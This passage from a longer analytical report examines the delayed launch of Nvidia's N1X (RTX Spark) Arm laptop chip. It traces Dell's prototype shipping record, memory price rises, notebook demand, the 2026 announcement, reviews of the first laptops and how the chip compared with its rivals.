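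Microsoft's *Windows 11, version 26H1 update history* lists no known issues, but this does not necessarily contradict heise online. Such lists normally cover problems on PCs that customers already own, so they would not show problems on an N1X prototype.

Even the engineers involved may have found it hard to assign blame. If a test laptop fails to wake from sleep, the cause could be Microsoft's kernel, Nvidia's driver, the PC maker's firmware or a chip flaw that one of them was supposed to work around. A PC maker could reasonably call any of these a Windows problem. The case for attributing part of the delay to Microsoft is strongest for the months before February 2026, because the necessary version of Windows was not yet available. For the months after that, the public evidence points to work specific to Nvidia's chip, but it does not show how Microsoft and Nvidia divided that work.

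## Laptop makers, memory prices and weak demand

A PC maker can decide to wait even when it has a working chip and a finished version of Windows. Expensive memory and weak demand for notebooks would both have been reasons to wait, and a chip that arrives at the wrong time of year can delay a laptop by several more months.

### How a late chip upsets a yearly range

PC makers plan most of their laptops as a yearly range. They typically show new models at CES in January or at Computex around the start of June, and launch others in autumn so they are in shops before Christmas. Dell's plan for the N1X, as SemiAccurate reported it, fits this pattern, because volume production in June 2025 would have been just in time for an autumn launch.

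On that schedule, if the chip had arrived two or three months late, Dell would have missed most of the Christmas season, and the next natural time to launch the laptop would have been with its spring range. A short chip delay can therefore delay a laptop by about half a year.

A PC maker can't put another processor in an N1X laptop, because the main board fits only that chip. But Dell could keep selling its 16-inch laptop without waiting for Nvidia. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's N1X Arm Chip For Consumers Spotted In Dell Laptop* (2026) mentions that the site had already reviewed the model with a different processor. Having that version limited Dell's losses from the delay and gave it less reason to rush out an unfinished N1X version.

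Waiting also meant stronger competition for Dell from laptops with Intel's new Panther Lake chips, which it would not have faced in autumn 2025. In early 2026, Gizmodo judged that these laptops had much better gaming performance and battery life than other low-power laptops (*Will an Nvidia Laptop Even Matter?*, 2026).

### The Dell 16 Premium

The best evidence of a PC maker's progress is a shipping record for a Dell laptop, dated 20 November 2025. The X user Olrak29_ found it on the website NBD Trade Data and posted it on 12 January 2026, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's long-awaited N1X Arm chip for consumer PCs spotted*. Its main terms are these:

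| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Dell 16 Premium | Dell's 2025 name for the 16-inch laptop in the range it had called XPS |
| N1X ES2 | Probably the second generation of Nvidia's engineering samples |
| DVT | Design validation test, the last stage before production trials |
| "engineering technical samples for R&D purposes" | The goods were for development, not for sale |

The record shows that Dell had built a 16-inch laptop around the N1X, and the DVT label indicates that it was at a late stage of development. PC Gamer had received DVT machines from some brands as review samples, and these often needed only a firmware update to match the retail version. HotHardware called DVT "essentially a release candidate phase" and thought the date fitted a launch in the first quarter of 2026.

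That reading is a little generous, because a laptop can stay in DVT for months. The record does not show how well the machine worked, whether it ran Windows reliably or whether Dell had set a launch date. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's elusive N1X SoC leaks out again* (2026) left open whether Dell meant to sell the laptop or only to show it as a concept at CES. The first RTX Spark machines went on sale nearly eleven months after the shipment.

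The "ES2" label indicates that Dell's laptop still had an engineering sample on 20 November, although Nvidia had already been selling the DGX Spark for five weeks with production versions of what is apparently the same silicon. The label is weak evidence that Nvidia was preparing a new stepping for laptops. Nvidia may instead have been testing the existing silicon with lower power limits and different firmware, or Dell may have been shipping a machine it had built months earlier.

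Dell dropped the Premium name at CES in January 2026 and went back to XPS, but did not launch an N1X laptop there. PC Gamer took the old name as a strong sign that Dell had planned to sell the machine in 2025. Tom's Hardware wondered whether the rebranding had ended the project, but described this as speculation. HotHardware gave the simpler explanation that Premium was still the current name when Dell shipped the samples.

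The later products support the simpler explanation. *Planning to buy an RTX Spark laptop?* (Hunt, 2026) lists a Dell XPS 16 among the models that buyers could preorder in October. It has the same screen size as the laptop in the record and uses Dell's new name for the same range, so it is probably that laptop's successor. Dell has not confirmed this and could have redesigned the machine in the meantime.

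According to the record, the laptop was still in DVT in late November, too late for Dell's original plan to release it in autumn 2025. Dell could still have launched it in early 2026, so something that happened after late November must explain why it missed that date too.

### The other leaked models

Gizmodo reported that the leaker Huang514613 had posted a list of Lenovo products with Nvidia's chips, from the Legion gaming and Yoga ranges. It also mentioned earlier leaks about an N1X laptop from Alienware, Dell's gaming brand. Alienware showed a lightweight gaming laptop at CES 2026, but only the timing connects it to the N1X. The company refused to explain the laptop or let reporters photograph it.

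| Leaked model | Evidence before the launch | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Dell 16 Premium | Shipping record, November 2025 | Probably the XPS 16 with RTX Spark |
| Lenovo Legion and Yoga | Product list from Huang514613 | Lenovo had RTX Spark machines in June 2026, but a match with the leaked models is unconfirmed |
| Alienware laptop | Earlier leaks | No confirmed RTX Spark product |

Nvidia named Dell and Lenovo among the companies that would sell RTX Spark computers in autumn 2026. Mujtaba tried machines from both in June (*Hands On With NVIDIA's First RTX Spark Laptops & PCs*, 2026). The leaks were therefore right about the companies but less reliable about the final models, which is normal for product lists that PC makers can still change.

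### What happened to memory prices

Memory prices rose sharply while Dell was testing its laptop. Companies building AI data centres were buying huge quantities, and the three main memory manufacturers prioritised the more profitable server market. *Navigating the volatile silicon market* (Patel, 2026) states that one rack of Nvidia's GB300 servers contains 17 terabytes of LPDDR5X, the type of memory the N1X uses. That is enough for about 130 N1X laptops with 128 GB each. Patel expected new factories to take years to catch up with demand.

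PC makers were slow to see how severe the memory shortage would become. On 26 November 2025, six days after the date on the shipping record, Bloomberg's *Tech Firms From Dell to HP Warn of Memory Chip Squeeze* (2025) reported that Dell and HP were warning of shortages and that Lenovo was stockpiling. Counterpoint, a market-research firm, was then forecasting that memory prices would rise 50% through the second quarter of 2026. By early February, Counterpoint Research's *Memory Prices Surge Up to 90% From Q4 2025* (2026) reported that they had already risen 80% to 90% in the first quarter.

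TrendForce, another research firm, similarly raised its forecast for the first-quarter increase in conventional memory prices from 55–60% to 90–95%, and expected PC memory prices to at least double, according to EMSNow. These are contract prices, which large buyers negotiate with manufacturers. Estimates of the LPDDR5X price increase that quarter varied more. TweakTown's *Analysts say PC DRAM pricing for Q1 2026 will hit record highs* cited a TrendForce figure of 88–93%, while Saleem's *Mobile DRAM Prices Expected To Increase By ~100% Quarter-Over-Quarter* gave 58–63%.

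Saleem also gave a price per gigabyte, which makes it possible to estimate the cost of a laptop's memory. According to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, contract prices for LPDDR5 had tripled since the first quarter of 2025, to about $10 per gigabyte, so the earlier price was about $3.33. Two further rises followed:

- Smartphone memory, which is also mostly LPDDR5X in expensive models, rose by more than 80% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Reshuffling the BoM* (2026). A rise of 80% gives about $18 per gigabyte.
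- For the third quarter, TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026) projected 8–13% for mobile memory, and TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) projected 13–18% for conventional memory. The full range gives about $19.40 to $21.20.

The table also lists prices from Framework, Patel's company, which sells memory at close to its own cost. *DIY PC maker Framework has needed monthly price hikes* gives its September 2025 price as $40 for 8 GB, or $5 per gigabyte. The later prices come from Patel. They are for DDR5, the replaceable memory in many laptops, so they are a comparison rather than the price of the N1X's memory.

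| Type of price | Per GB | 32 GB | 128 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPDDR5 contract, first quarter of 2025 | $3.33 | $107 | $427 |
| LPDDR5 contract, early 2026 | $10 | $320 | $1,280 |
| LPDDR5X estimate, second quarter of 2026 | $18 | $576 | $2,304 |
| LPDDR5X estimate, third quarter of 2026 | $19.40–21.20 | $620–680 | $2,490–2,720 |
| Framework DDR5, September 2025 | $5 | $160 | $640 |
| Framework DDR5, December 2025 | $10 | $320 | $1,280 |
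| Framework DDR5, March 2026 | $13–18 | $416–576 | $1,664–2,304 |

By these estimates, the memory in a 32 GB laptop cost a PC maker over $500 more in the third quarter of 2026 than in early 2025, and the memory in a 128 GB laptop cost over $2,000 more. The estimates are rough because they combine figures from different firms, and large PC makers don't publish what they pay.

Two checks suggest that the scale is about right. In December 2025, Dell planned to add $130 to $230 to the price of business PCs with 32 GB of memory and $520 to $765 to those with 128 GB, according to TrendForce, which cited Business Insider. That is roughly $4 to $7 per gigabyte, close to the $6.67 rise in the LPDDR5 contract price by early 2026. In July 2026, TechSpot's *Framework nearly doubles Laptop 13 Pro memory prices overnight* (2026) reported that the price of a 32 GB LPDDR5X module had risen from $439 to $800,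 which is $25 per gigabyte. Patel wrote that even the higher price was below the new cost, though Framework later found a limited quantity at a lower price.

### Whether memory moved the launch date

No source here shows that memory prices changed the N1X's launch date. HotHardware came closest in January 2026, when it argued that a niche chip with a wide LPDDR5X connection would suffer early from the memory shortage. The worry was reasonable, but the site had no evidence that Nvidia or Dell had postponed anything because of the shortage.

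High memory prices could not have caused the first delay, though they could have affected the later part. DigiTimes and SemiAccurate reported in July 2025 that the chip had been delayed to 2026, and Framework was still selling memory for $5 per gigabyte that September.

PC makers do not appear to have been waiting for cheaper memory, since they chose October 2026, when prices were probably still close to their peak. Qualcomm's new laptops also went on sale months earlier in the same memory market. Futurum's *ASUS Q2 FY 2026 Earnings Hit Record Revenue on AI Servers* reports that shipments of the Asus Ascent GX10, a small workstation with the GB10 and 128 GB of memory, tripled from the first quarter of 2026 to the second. Asus could evidently get both the chips and the memory for those machines before it had any RTX Spark laptops to sell.

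A memory shortage could still delay a product. TrendForce wrote that postponing upgrades had become an essential way for laptop makers to save money. Framework paused production of a small storage card because its memory chips had become too expensive, but for whole computers it mostly raised prices or reduced memory. The Shortcut's *Framework announces price hikes for its Desktop and Mainframe systems* reported that Framework's 128 GB desktop, which also has soldered LPDDR5X, had gone up by $460 to $2,459, and the 32 GB version by only $40.

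The delay probably did more to raise the price of N1X laptops than memory prices did to cause the delay. Gizmodo warned of this in early 2026. A PC maker that launched in autumn 2025 could have used memory bought before the worst increases, but one that launched a year later had to pay the new prices or use up its stockpile. Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026) reported SemiAnalysis's view that Nvidia pays well below market rates for memory. That would have helped laptop buyers only if Nvidia had offered PC makers the same rates.

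### Weak demand and the plan to sell to businesses first

DigiTimes reported in July 2025 that weak demand for notebooks was one of three causes of the N1X's delay. But according to TweakTown, PC shipments in the last quarter of 2025 were much higher than expected, which helped push up memory prices. A PC maker with a finished N1X laptop that winter would have had customers, though some may have been buying early to avoid price rises.

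Demand looked weaker in 2026, largely because memory had become more expensive. TrendForce cut its forecast for notebook production that year from 1.7% growth to a 2.4% decline, according to EMSNow's *Rising Memory Prices Weigh on Consumer Markets*. In March, TrendForce (2026) estimated that memory and storage had grown from about 15% to more than 30% of the cost of a notebook's parts, and that the price of a $900 notebook might have to rise by over 30%. By July it expected higher prices to reduce shipments for the full year.

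Asus, by contrast, said in August that the market response to its RTX Spark laptops had "far exceeded our expectations," according to Hunt (2026), in *ASUS laptops with NVIDIA RTX Spark chips are in high demand*. Its sales partners had reserved all the machines it had planned to make, and it was ordering more chips. *Elkapkodták az NVIDIA RTX Spark laptopokat* (Hardware Compass, 2026), a short Hungarian news item, reported that MSI's first batch was also gone, with strong interest from China, Taiwan and the United States.

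These orders came from retailers, and sales to the public might not match them, as MPAK noted in *Партнёры Asus уже «раскупили» все изначально запланированные объёмы выпуска ноутбуков* (2026). Asus also gave no numbers, according to Digital Citizen's *ASUS Says RTX Spark Laptop Demand Has Exceeded Expectations* (2026). If Asus had planned a small batch because it expected a weak market, the batch would have been easy to sell. Asus was also the only major Windows PC brand whose shipments were growing, according to Quartr's *ASUS (2357) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

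The two sets of evidence are compatible, because buyers can cut back on ordinary notebooks while retailers compete for a limited supply of a new, expensive one. But Asus's statement makes it hard to argue that PC makers were still holding back the N1X in summer 2026 because nobody wanted it. It is much weaker evidence about July 2025, when the chip had no public price, brand or confirmed performance, and a cautious PC maker might well have been content to wait.

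DigiTimes had also reported that Nvidia and MediaTek would start with business machines. This made some sense because companies were still buying PCs. Asus's shipments of business PCs had grown by more than 50% a year for six quarters, according to Quartr. Yet in June 2026 Nvidia presented the RTX Spark as a chip for creators, AI developers and gamers, and the Dell laptop in Hunt's list belongs to the XPS range, not its Dell Pro business range. Nvidia had either dropped the plan by then or never held it as firmly as DigiTimes' sources believed. The drawbacks of Windows 11 version 26H1 for companies may have been one reason to drop it.

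## What was launched in June 2026 and what reached buyers in October

Nvidia announced the RTX Spark chip on 1 June 2026 without a price or an exact sale date. Retailers took reservations for RTX Spark laptops that summer, before reviewers had tested a finished one. The first full reviews appeared on 15 October, the day before sales began.

### What Nvidia announced

Nvidia presented the RTX Spark in Taipei mainly as a chip for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on the owner's computer. Asus, Dell, HP, Lenovo, Microsoft and MSI would sell laptops and small desktops "this fall", and Acer and Gigabyte would follow. The laptops would have 14- to 16-inch screens, and the lightest would weigh three pounds (about 1.4 kg).

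Nvidia was specific about the hardware but vague about most things a reviewer could measure. It promised "all-day battery life" without saying how many hours that meant, and published no comparison with a rival chip. It claimed the chip could run demanding games at 1440p and over 100 frames per second, but did not name the games or settings.

In its release, Nvidia counts DLSS, its software for raising frame rates, toward the claimed 100 frames per second. DLSS can enlarge a picture drawn at low resolution or insert computer-generated frames between those the game has drawn. If it generated every second frame, a game running at 50 frames per second would display 100. Wccftech instead treated the 100 frames as a starting point that DLSS would improve on.

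There were no official prices, but analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley expected N1X laptops to cost at least $2,899 and models with the smaller N1 to start at $1,799, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia RTX Spark laptop prices tipped*.

### What visitors could try in June

Working laptops existed in June, but accounts differ on how freely people could use them. Wccftech complained that Nvidia had only teased gaming performance without properly demonstrating it. In PC Gamer's *This is me playing Alan Wake 2's native Arm build*, the writer played games on a pre-release Surface Laptop Ultra, Microsoft's RTX Spark machine, but "under careful watch" to keep them out of the settings. *Alan Wake 2* ran as a native Arm program, while *Pragmata* and an *Indiana Jones* game ran through Prism, and the writer noticed little difference between them.

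The Shortcut's *Surface Laptop Ultra hands-on review* was more enthusiastic, reporting that several games with ray tracing (realistic but demanding lighting effects) ran at over 60 frames per second at full resolution. But visitors had no access to the settings, so they could not tell how many of those frames DLSS had generated. Windows Central reported that the fans in several demonstration machines ran at full speed and were audible from a few feet away, though the laptop was almost silent in normal use.

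In these sessions, four months before sales began, Nvidia and Microsoft had laptops running demanding games under Windows. The sessions could not establish whether the laptops slept reliably, how long their batteries lasted or how often programs crashed.

### Configurations, prices and dates

Nvidia gave more details in early September at the IFA electronics show in Berlin. Timm's *Ab Oktober* reports that the N1X would come in two versions, with 24 to 128 GB of memory, and that sales would start "from October".

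| | Smaller N1X | Full N1X |
|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | 18 | 20 |
| Graphics cores | 5,120 | 6,144 |
| Available in | Laptops | Laptops and mini-PCs |

Chip companies often create a smaller version of a chip by switching off parts of the full one. This lets them sell dies on which dust or a similar accident has ruined a core or two. A design fault affects every copy of a chip, so the smaller N1X is not evidence of the design faults that SemiAccurate reported.

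PC makers opened pre-orders on 7 October, with prices starting at $2,599, and the first laptops reached buyers on 16 October. Mini-PCs followed on 18 November, when MSI's EdgeMesa went on sale, according to Timm's *MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ mit Nvidia RTX Spark im Test*.

| Machine | Memory | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Surface Laptop Ultra, base model | 24 GB | $2,599 |
| Surface Laptop Ultra, top version of the chip | 128 GB | About $5,900 |
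| HP OmniBook Ultra 16, base model | 32 GB | $3,199 |
| MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ mini-PC, 1 TB of storage | 64 GB | €4,599 |
| MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ mini-PC, 4 TB of storage | 128 GB | €7,999 |

The starting price was $300 below Morgan Stanley's estimate, but at that price buyers got the smaller chip, with 24 GB of memory and 512 GB of storage. The $1,799 model never appeared. The two Surface models in the table differ in price by about $3,300. At the memory prices estimated for the third quarter, the extra 104 GB of memory alone would account for at least $2,000 of that.

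Most of the reviews below cover expensive versions. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra Review* (Barr, 2026) covers a Surface with the full chip and 128 GB of memory, and HotHardware's *HP Omnibook Ultra 16 Review* (Killian, 2026) covers an HP that cost $6,229. Tom's Hardware also tested a top-end Surface (*We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra*). The $2,599 model has two fewer CPU cores and 17% fewer graphics cores, so its results should be lower.

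### Processor speed

Reviewers agreed that the N1X is fast in programs that use many cores but slow in those that depend on one. Chiappetta listed low single-thread scores among the chip's few weaknesses. Hellard (2026), in *The Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra has all the on-device AI*, praised the Surface's multi-core performance but criticised its single-core speed.

Single-core speed matters because much everyday software, including parts of every web browser, runs mostly on one core at a time. That probably explains why Killian found the $6,229 HP underwhelming in web and office programs.

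Prototype benchmarks were consistent with these verdicts. An early Surface scored 540 points on one core and 5,771 on all 20 in Cinebench 2026, which measures how quickly a processor renders a 3D scene. It drew about 50 watts and used a hidden high-performance setting and unfinished drivers. TweakTown's *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Cinebench score spotted, matches the Apple M3 MAX* equates the multi-core score with that of Apple's M3 Max, a chip from 2023. Notebookcheck judged the result similar to those of AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 and Intel's Core Ultra X9 388H, but noticeably behind Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite and Apple's M5 Max in both tests.

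Tom's Hardware reported that another Surface prototype scored 1,386 points in the older Cinebench 2024's multi-core test, fewer than a MacBook with Apple's 12-core M4 Pro. The prototype had only 24 GB of memory, so it may have contained the 18-core chip.

### Games and local AI

Two German sites tested finished laptops in more detail. Timm reviewed the Asus ProArt P16 for ComputerBase, while Schilling, in *Von Gaming bis Agentic AI*, tested the Surface Laptop Ultra for Hardwareluxx. TweakPC's *Nvidia RTX Spark im Test* (2026) summarises both sets of results:

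| Test | Laptop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Gears of War: E-Day* | Asus | Up to 20% slower than a laptop with a GeForce RTX 5070 |
| *Cyberpunk 2077* in 4K | Asus | Ahead of two GeForce laptops that ran out of graphics memory |
| Four games against AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | Surface | Faster in three, and by about 15% on average |
| AI agent analysing data | Surface | 57 seconds, against 215 for the AMD chip |
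| AI image generation | Surface | 37.7 pictures a minute, against 5.4 for the AMD chip |

In *Gears of War*, the Arm cores could not prepare frames fast enough to keep the graphics processor busy. *Cyberpunk* at 4K puts more of the load on the graphics processor and its memory, so the N1X did much better. But the GeForce laptops had only 8 GB of graphics memory, and TweakPC thought they would probably have beaten the N1X with more.

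Memory also made a large difference on the Surface. *007 First Light* ran at 60.1 frames per second when the graphics processor could use 62.5 GB, up from 34.5 with 8 GB. The base model can't repeat that test because it has only 24 GB in total. On models with more memory, the graphics processor can use up to three-quarters of it, and the same share of 24 GB would be 18 GB.

None of the four games Hardwareluxx tested averaged 60 frames per second at the settings it chose for the comparison with AMD. Nvidia's claim of over 100 frames per second could still be true, because it relied on DLSS and on settings Nvidia did not publish, but the results show that buyers should not expect such frame rates in every new game at high settings.

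The chip's clearest success was in AI, although the two machines ran different AI software, so not all of the gap comes from the hardware. Tom's Hardware was also impressed by the chip's local AI performance but thought it was weaker at gaming.

### Running x86 programs

Prism worked well enough for reviewers to recommend the laptops. However, Barr found that some demanding programs, especially games, took longer to load than on any x86 PC, "and not just the first time". Prism saves its translations for reuse, but some programs generate new instructions every time they run, and an emulator has to translate those again.

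Windows Central reported in June that Microsoft had tuned Prism specifically for the N1X. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra review* found that Windows on Arm worked better on the Surface than ever. It credited years of work by Microsoft and Qualcomm, which means much of the improvement would have existed without Nvidia.

The day before sales began, Chiappetta listed "some anti-cheat incompatibility" in games as a drawback. Nvidia had announced more than four months earlier that game companies were supporting the platform.

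### Battery life, sleep and external displays

Reviewers disagreed most about battery life. Barr wrote that the Surface could last a working day and performed just as well unplugged. Killian called the HP's battery life mediocre, and Hellard was disappointed by the Surface's. TechRadar's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra review*, published on 21 November, found the Surface's battery life "drastically shorter" than a MacBook Pro's.

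These verdicts are partly compatible, since a laptop can last through eight hours of light work and still run out long before a MacBook. Measured battery life also depends on the test. Microsoft based its figure for the Surface on playing a locally stored video file on a pre-production machine. Video playback uses little power on a modern chip because a small dedicated circuit decodes the video while most of the processor is idle. Web browsing or running an AI model uses much more.

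A test of a prototype suggests that drivers were still affecting battery life shortly before the launch. The tester, Fouquin, first measured 7 to 8 watts at idle with drivers dated November 2025. With newer preview drivers, the laptop drew 12 to 23 watts at idle, depending on the power setting, according to TechSpot. At those rates, a 70-watt-hour battery would last nine to ten hours in an idle laptop with the old drivers and three to six with the new ones. The finished laptops evidently did better than the worst of these figures, so Nvidia or Microsoft must have fixed at least part of the problem.

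Nvidia had Windows drivers that could run a Surface laptop by about November 2025, the month Dell shipped its design-validation sample. The software was far enough along for benchmarks nearly a year before the launch, but it was not finished. The prototype had trouble with screen brightness zones, HDR, touch input and G-Sync, which matches the screen's refresh rate to the game's frame rate. Tom's Hardware also reported that the power settings behaved erratically. Some of these faults could have been in the prototype's screen rather than in the chip or its drivers.

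The reviews say less about sleep and external monitors, the functions that the reported display and power faults would be most likely to affect. Neither is among the drawbacks that TechRadar, Tom's Hardware, Gizmodo and IT Pro list for the Surface, though Gizmodo mentions "software bugs and other quirks". Reviewers would probably have complained specifically about a laptop that regularly failed to wake up, but someone who had the machine for a week could easily miss a fault that affects only one model of monitor.

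### Favourable and critical verdicts

The first reviews were more favourable than critical. Barr gave the Surface four points out of five and thought it might be his favourite laptop of the year. Bowden (2026), in *I've lived with Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra*, considered it the closest Windows had come to a MacBook Pro. Bray (2026), in *Asus ProArt P16 (2026) review*, called the Asus "pretty darn good", and Quijano (2026), in *First look at the Asus ProArt P16 powered by Nvidia’s RTX Spark*, praised its graphics and "promising software ecosystem".

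Critics mostly accepted that the hardware was good but doubted that many people needed it. TechRadar found the Surface difficult to recommend except to creative professionals who need a lot of graphics power and also use local AI. Tom's Hardware saw nothing new in it for Windows users who don't run AI models. According to TweakPC, Hardwareluxx concluded that an ordinary x86 laptop was usually the better choice for consumers and gamers.

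Fan noise seems to depend on the laptop as much as on the chip. Tom's Hardware complained about the Surface's fans, but Killian praised the HP for running cool and quiet.

### How SemiAccurate's claims held up

Just before the announcement, Demerjian wrote that the chip was over its power target, under its performance target and very expensive. He also suggested that the launch was a second publicity stunt and that Nvidia would keep Linux off the consumer machines.

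He was right about the price. Even reviewers who liked the laptops called them expensive, and buyers had to pay that price regardless of the memory market. The base Surface cost $300 less than the new 14-inch MacBook Pro, but TechRadar considered the MacBook better value because it had twice the storage and a better screen.

The publicity-stunt claim was wrong. Demerjian wrote that the chip looked "less and less like a real product", but several companies were selling it less than five months later. His scepticism was more reasonable than it looks now, because in May Nvidia had not given a price or a date.

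Nobody outside the companies can check the claim about power, because Nvidia has not published its internal target. Notebookcheck reported that a Surface prototype had a limit of 80 watts for sustained work and 95 watts for short bursts, close to Nvidia's official 80-watt maximum for laptops. Wccftech gave 110 watts for the same laptop, possibly because it counted the cooling system's capacity or the power of other parts. Nvidia could have missed a lower target and then set the official rating to match what the chip needed.

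The chip can use 140 watts in the mini-PC, compared with 80 in a laptop, and Nvidia told ComputerBase that this makes it up to 15% faster. By that figure, the laptop version keeps at least 87% of the full speed with 57% of the power. If the chip had needed far more power than a laptop could supply, it should have lost more speed. It could still have missed a target, especially for power use at idle, which affects battery life more.

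The performance target is also secret. Weak single-core scores would fit Demerjian's claim, but also a chip that performed as its designers intended in 2024 and went on sale two years later. The graphics processor roughly matched a GeForce RTX 5070 laptop when the CPU wasn't limiting it, so any large shortfall was more likely in the CPU than in the graphics.

Demerjian presented the Linux claim as something he had heard, not as established fact. Nvidia or a PC maker could lock Linux out by making the firmware start only approved operating systems. Linux could also fail on these laptops without a lock, if nobody had written drivers for their screens, keyboards or sleep functions. Nobody appears to have published a test of installing Linux on a retail RTX Spark laptop, so the claim remains unresolved. The silicon itself can run Linux, as it does in the DGX Spark.

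### What the wait cost in competitiveness

The delay hurt the CPU most. Arm introduced the N1X's fast core, the Cortex-X925, in 2024. By October 2026 the chip's cores were two to three generations old, according to TweakPC's summary of ComputerBase's test.

The table compares the single-core score of a chip labelled N1x in the 2025 Geekbench leak (3,096 points) with typical scores for its rivals. The mid-2025 scores are rounded, and the 2026 scores come from Notebookcheck.

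| Chip | Single-core score | N1X in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| **On sale in mid-2025** | | |
| Apple M4 | About 3,800 | 19% slower |
| Fastest Qualcomm Snapdragon X Elite | About 2,900 | 7% faster |
| Fast Intel and AMD laptop chips | About 3,000 | Roughly equal |
| **On sale in October 2026** | | |
| Apple M5 Max | 4,335 | 29% slower |
| Apple M5 | 4,195 | 26% slower |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite | 3,826 | 19% slower |
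| Intel Core Ultra 9 290HX Plus | 3,147 | 2% slower |

The comparison is approximate, because the leaked machine may not have been a laptop and different versions of Geekbench can give slightly different scores. Notebookcheck also ranked a laptop with AMD's Ryzen AI 9 HX 470 below the Intel machine, so the N1X was probably close to AMD's chip as well.

During the delay, Nvidia lost the most ground to Qualcomm and very little to Intel. In mid-2025 the N1X could have been the fastest Arm chip for Windows on a single core, by a small margin. By the time the N1X went on sale, Qualcomm's new chip was well ahead and already available in laptops. Apple had been ahead all along and increased its lead. It had also begun selling the M6, which is not in the table.

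In Notebookcheck's June comparison, the N1X with all cores in use was almost a third slower than the M5 Pro and M5 Max but nearly level with Intel's Core Ultra 9 290HX Plus. Having 20 cores partly made up for their older design.

The graphics processor aged better. In October 2026, ComputerBase still compared it with the GeForce RTX 5070 laptop chip, a 2025 product. The N1X beat Apple's M6 by 20% when rendering in the 3D program Blender. Tom's Guide's *I benchmarked Nvidia's RTX Spark* also found Apple ahead on the CPU and Nvidia ahead on graphics. AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, the closest x86 rival with a large shared memory, had been on sale since early 2025, so Nvidia's lead over it would probably have been similar a year earlier.

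The later launch may have helped Nvidia promote the chip for local AI. Nvidia built its June presentation around agents such as OpenClaw, which became popular only in early 2026. In autumn 2025, ordinary buyers would have had fewer reasons to want 128 GB of memory in a laptop, though the memory would have been much cheaper.

### Supply and sales up to December 2026

Asus had reported strong advance orders in August, but neither Nvidia nor the PC makers appear to have published retail sales figures by early December. The limited evidence from shops does not suggest a severe shortage of the cheapest model. TechRadar's review of 21 November listed the base Surface at $2,537 on Amazon, about 2% below its official price. The discount could be an ordinary Black Friday offer, and it is weak evidence about the supply of the 128 GB models, which need more than five times as much memory.
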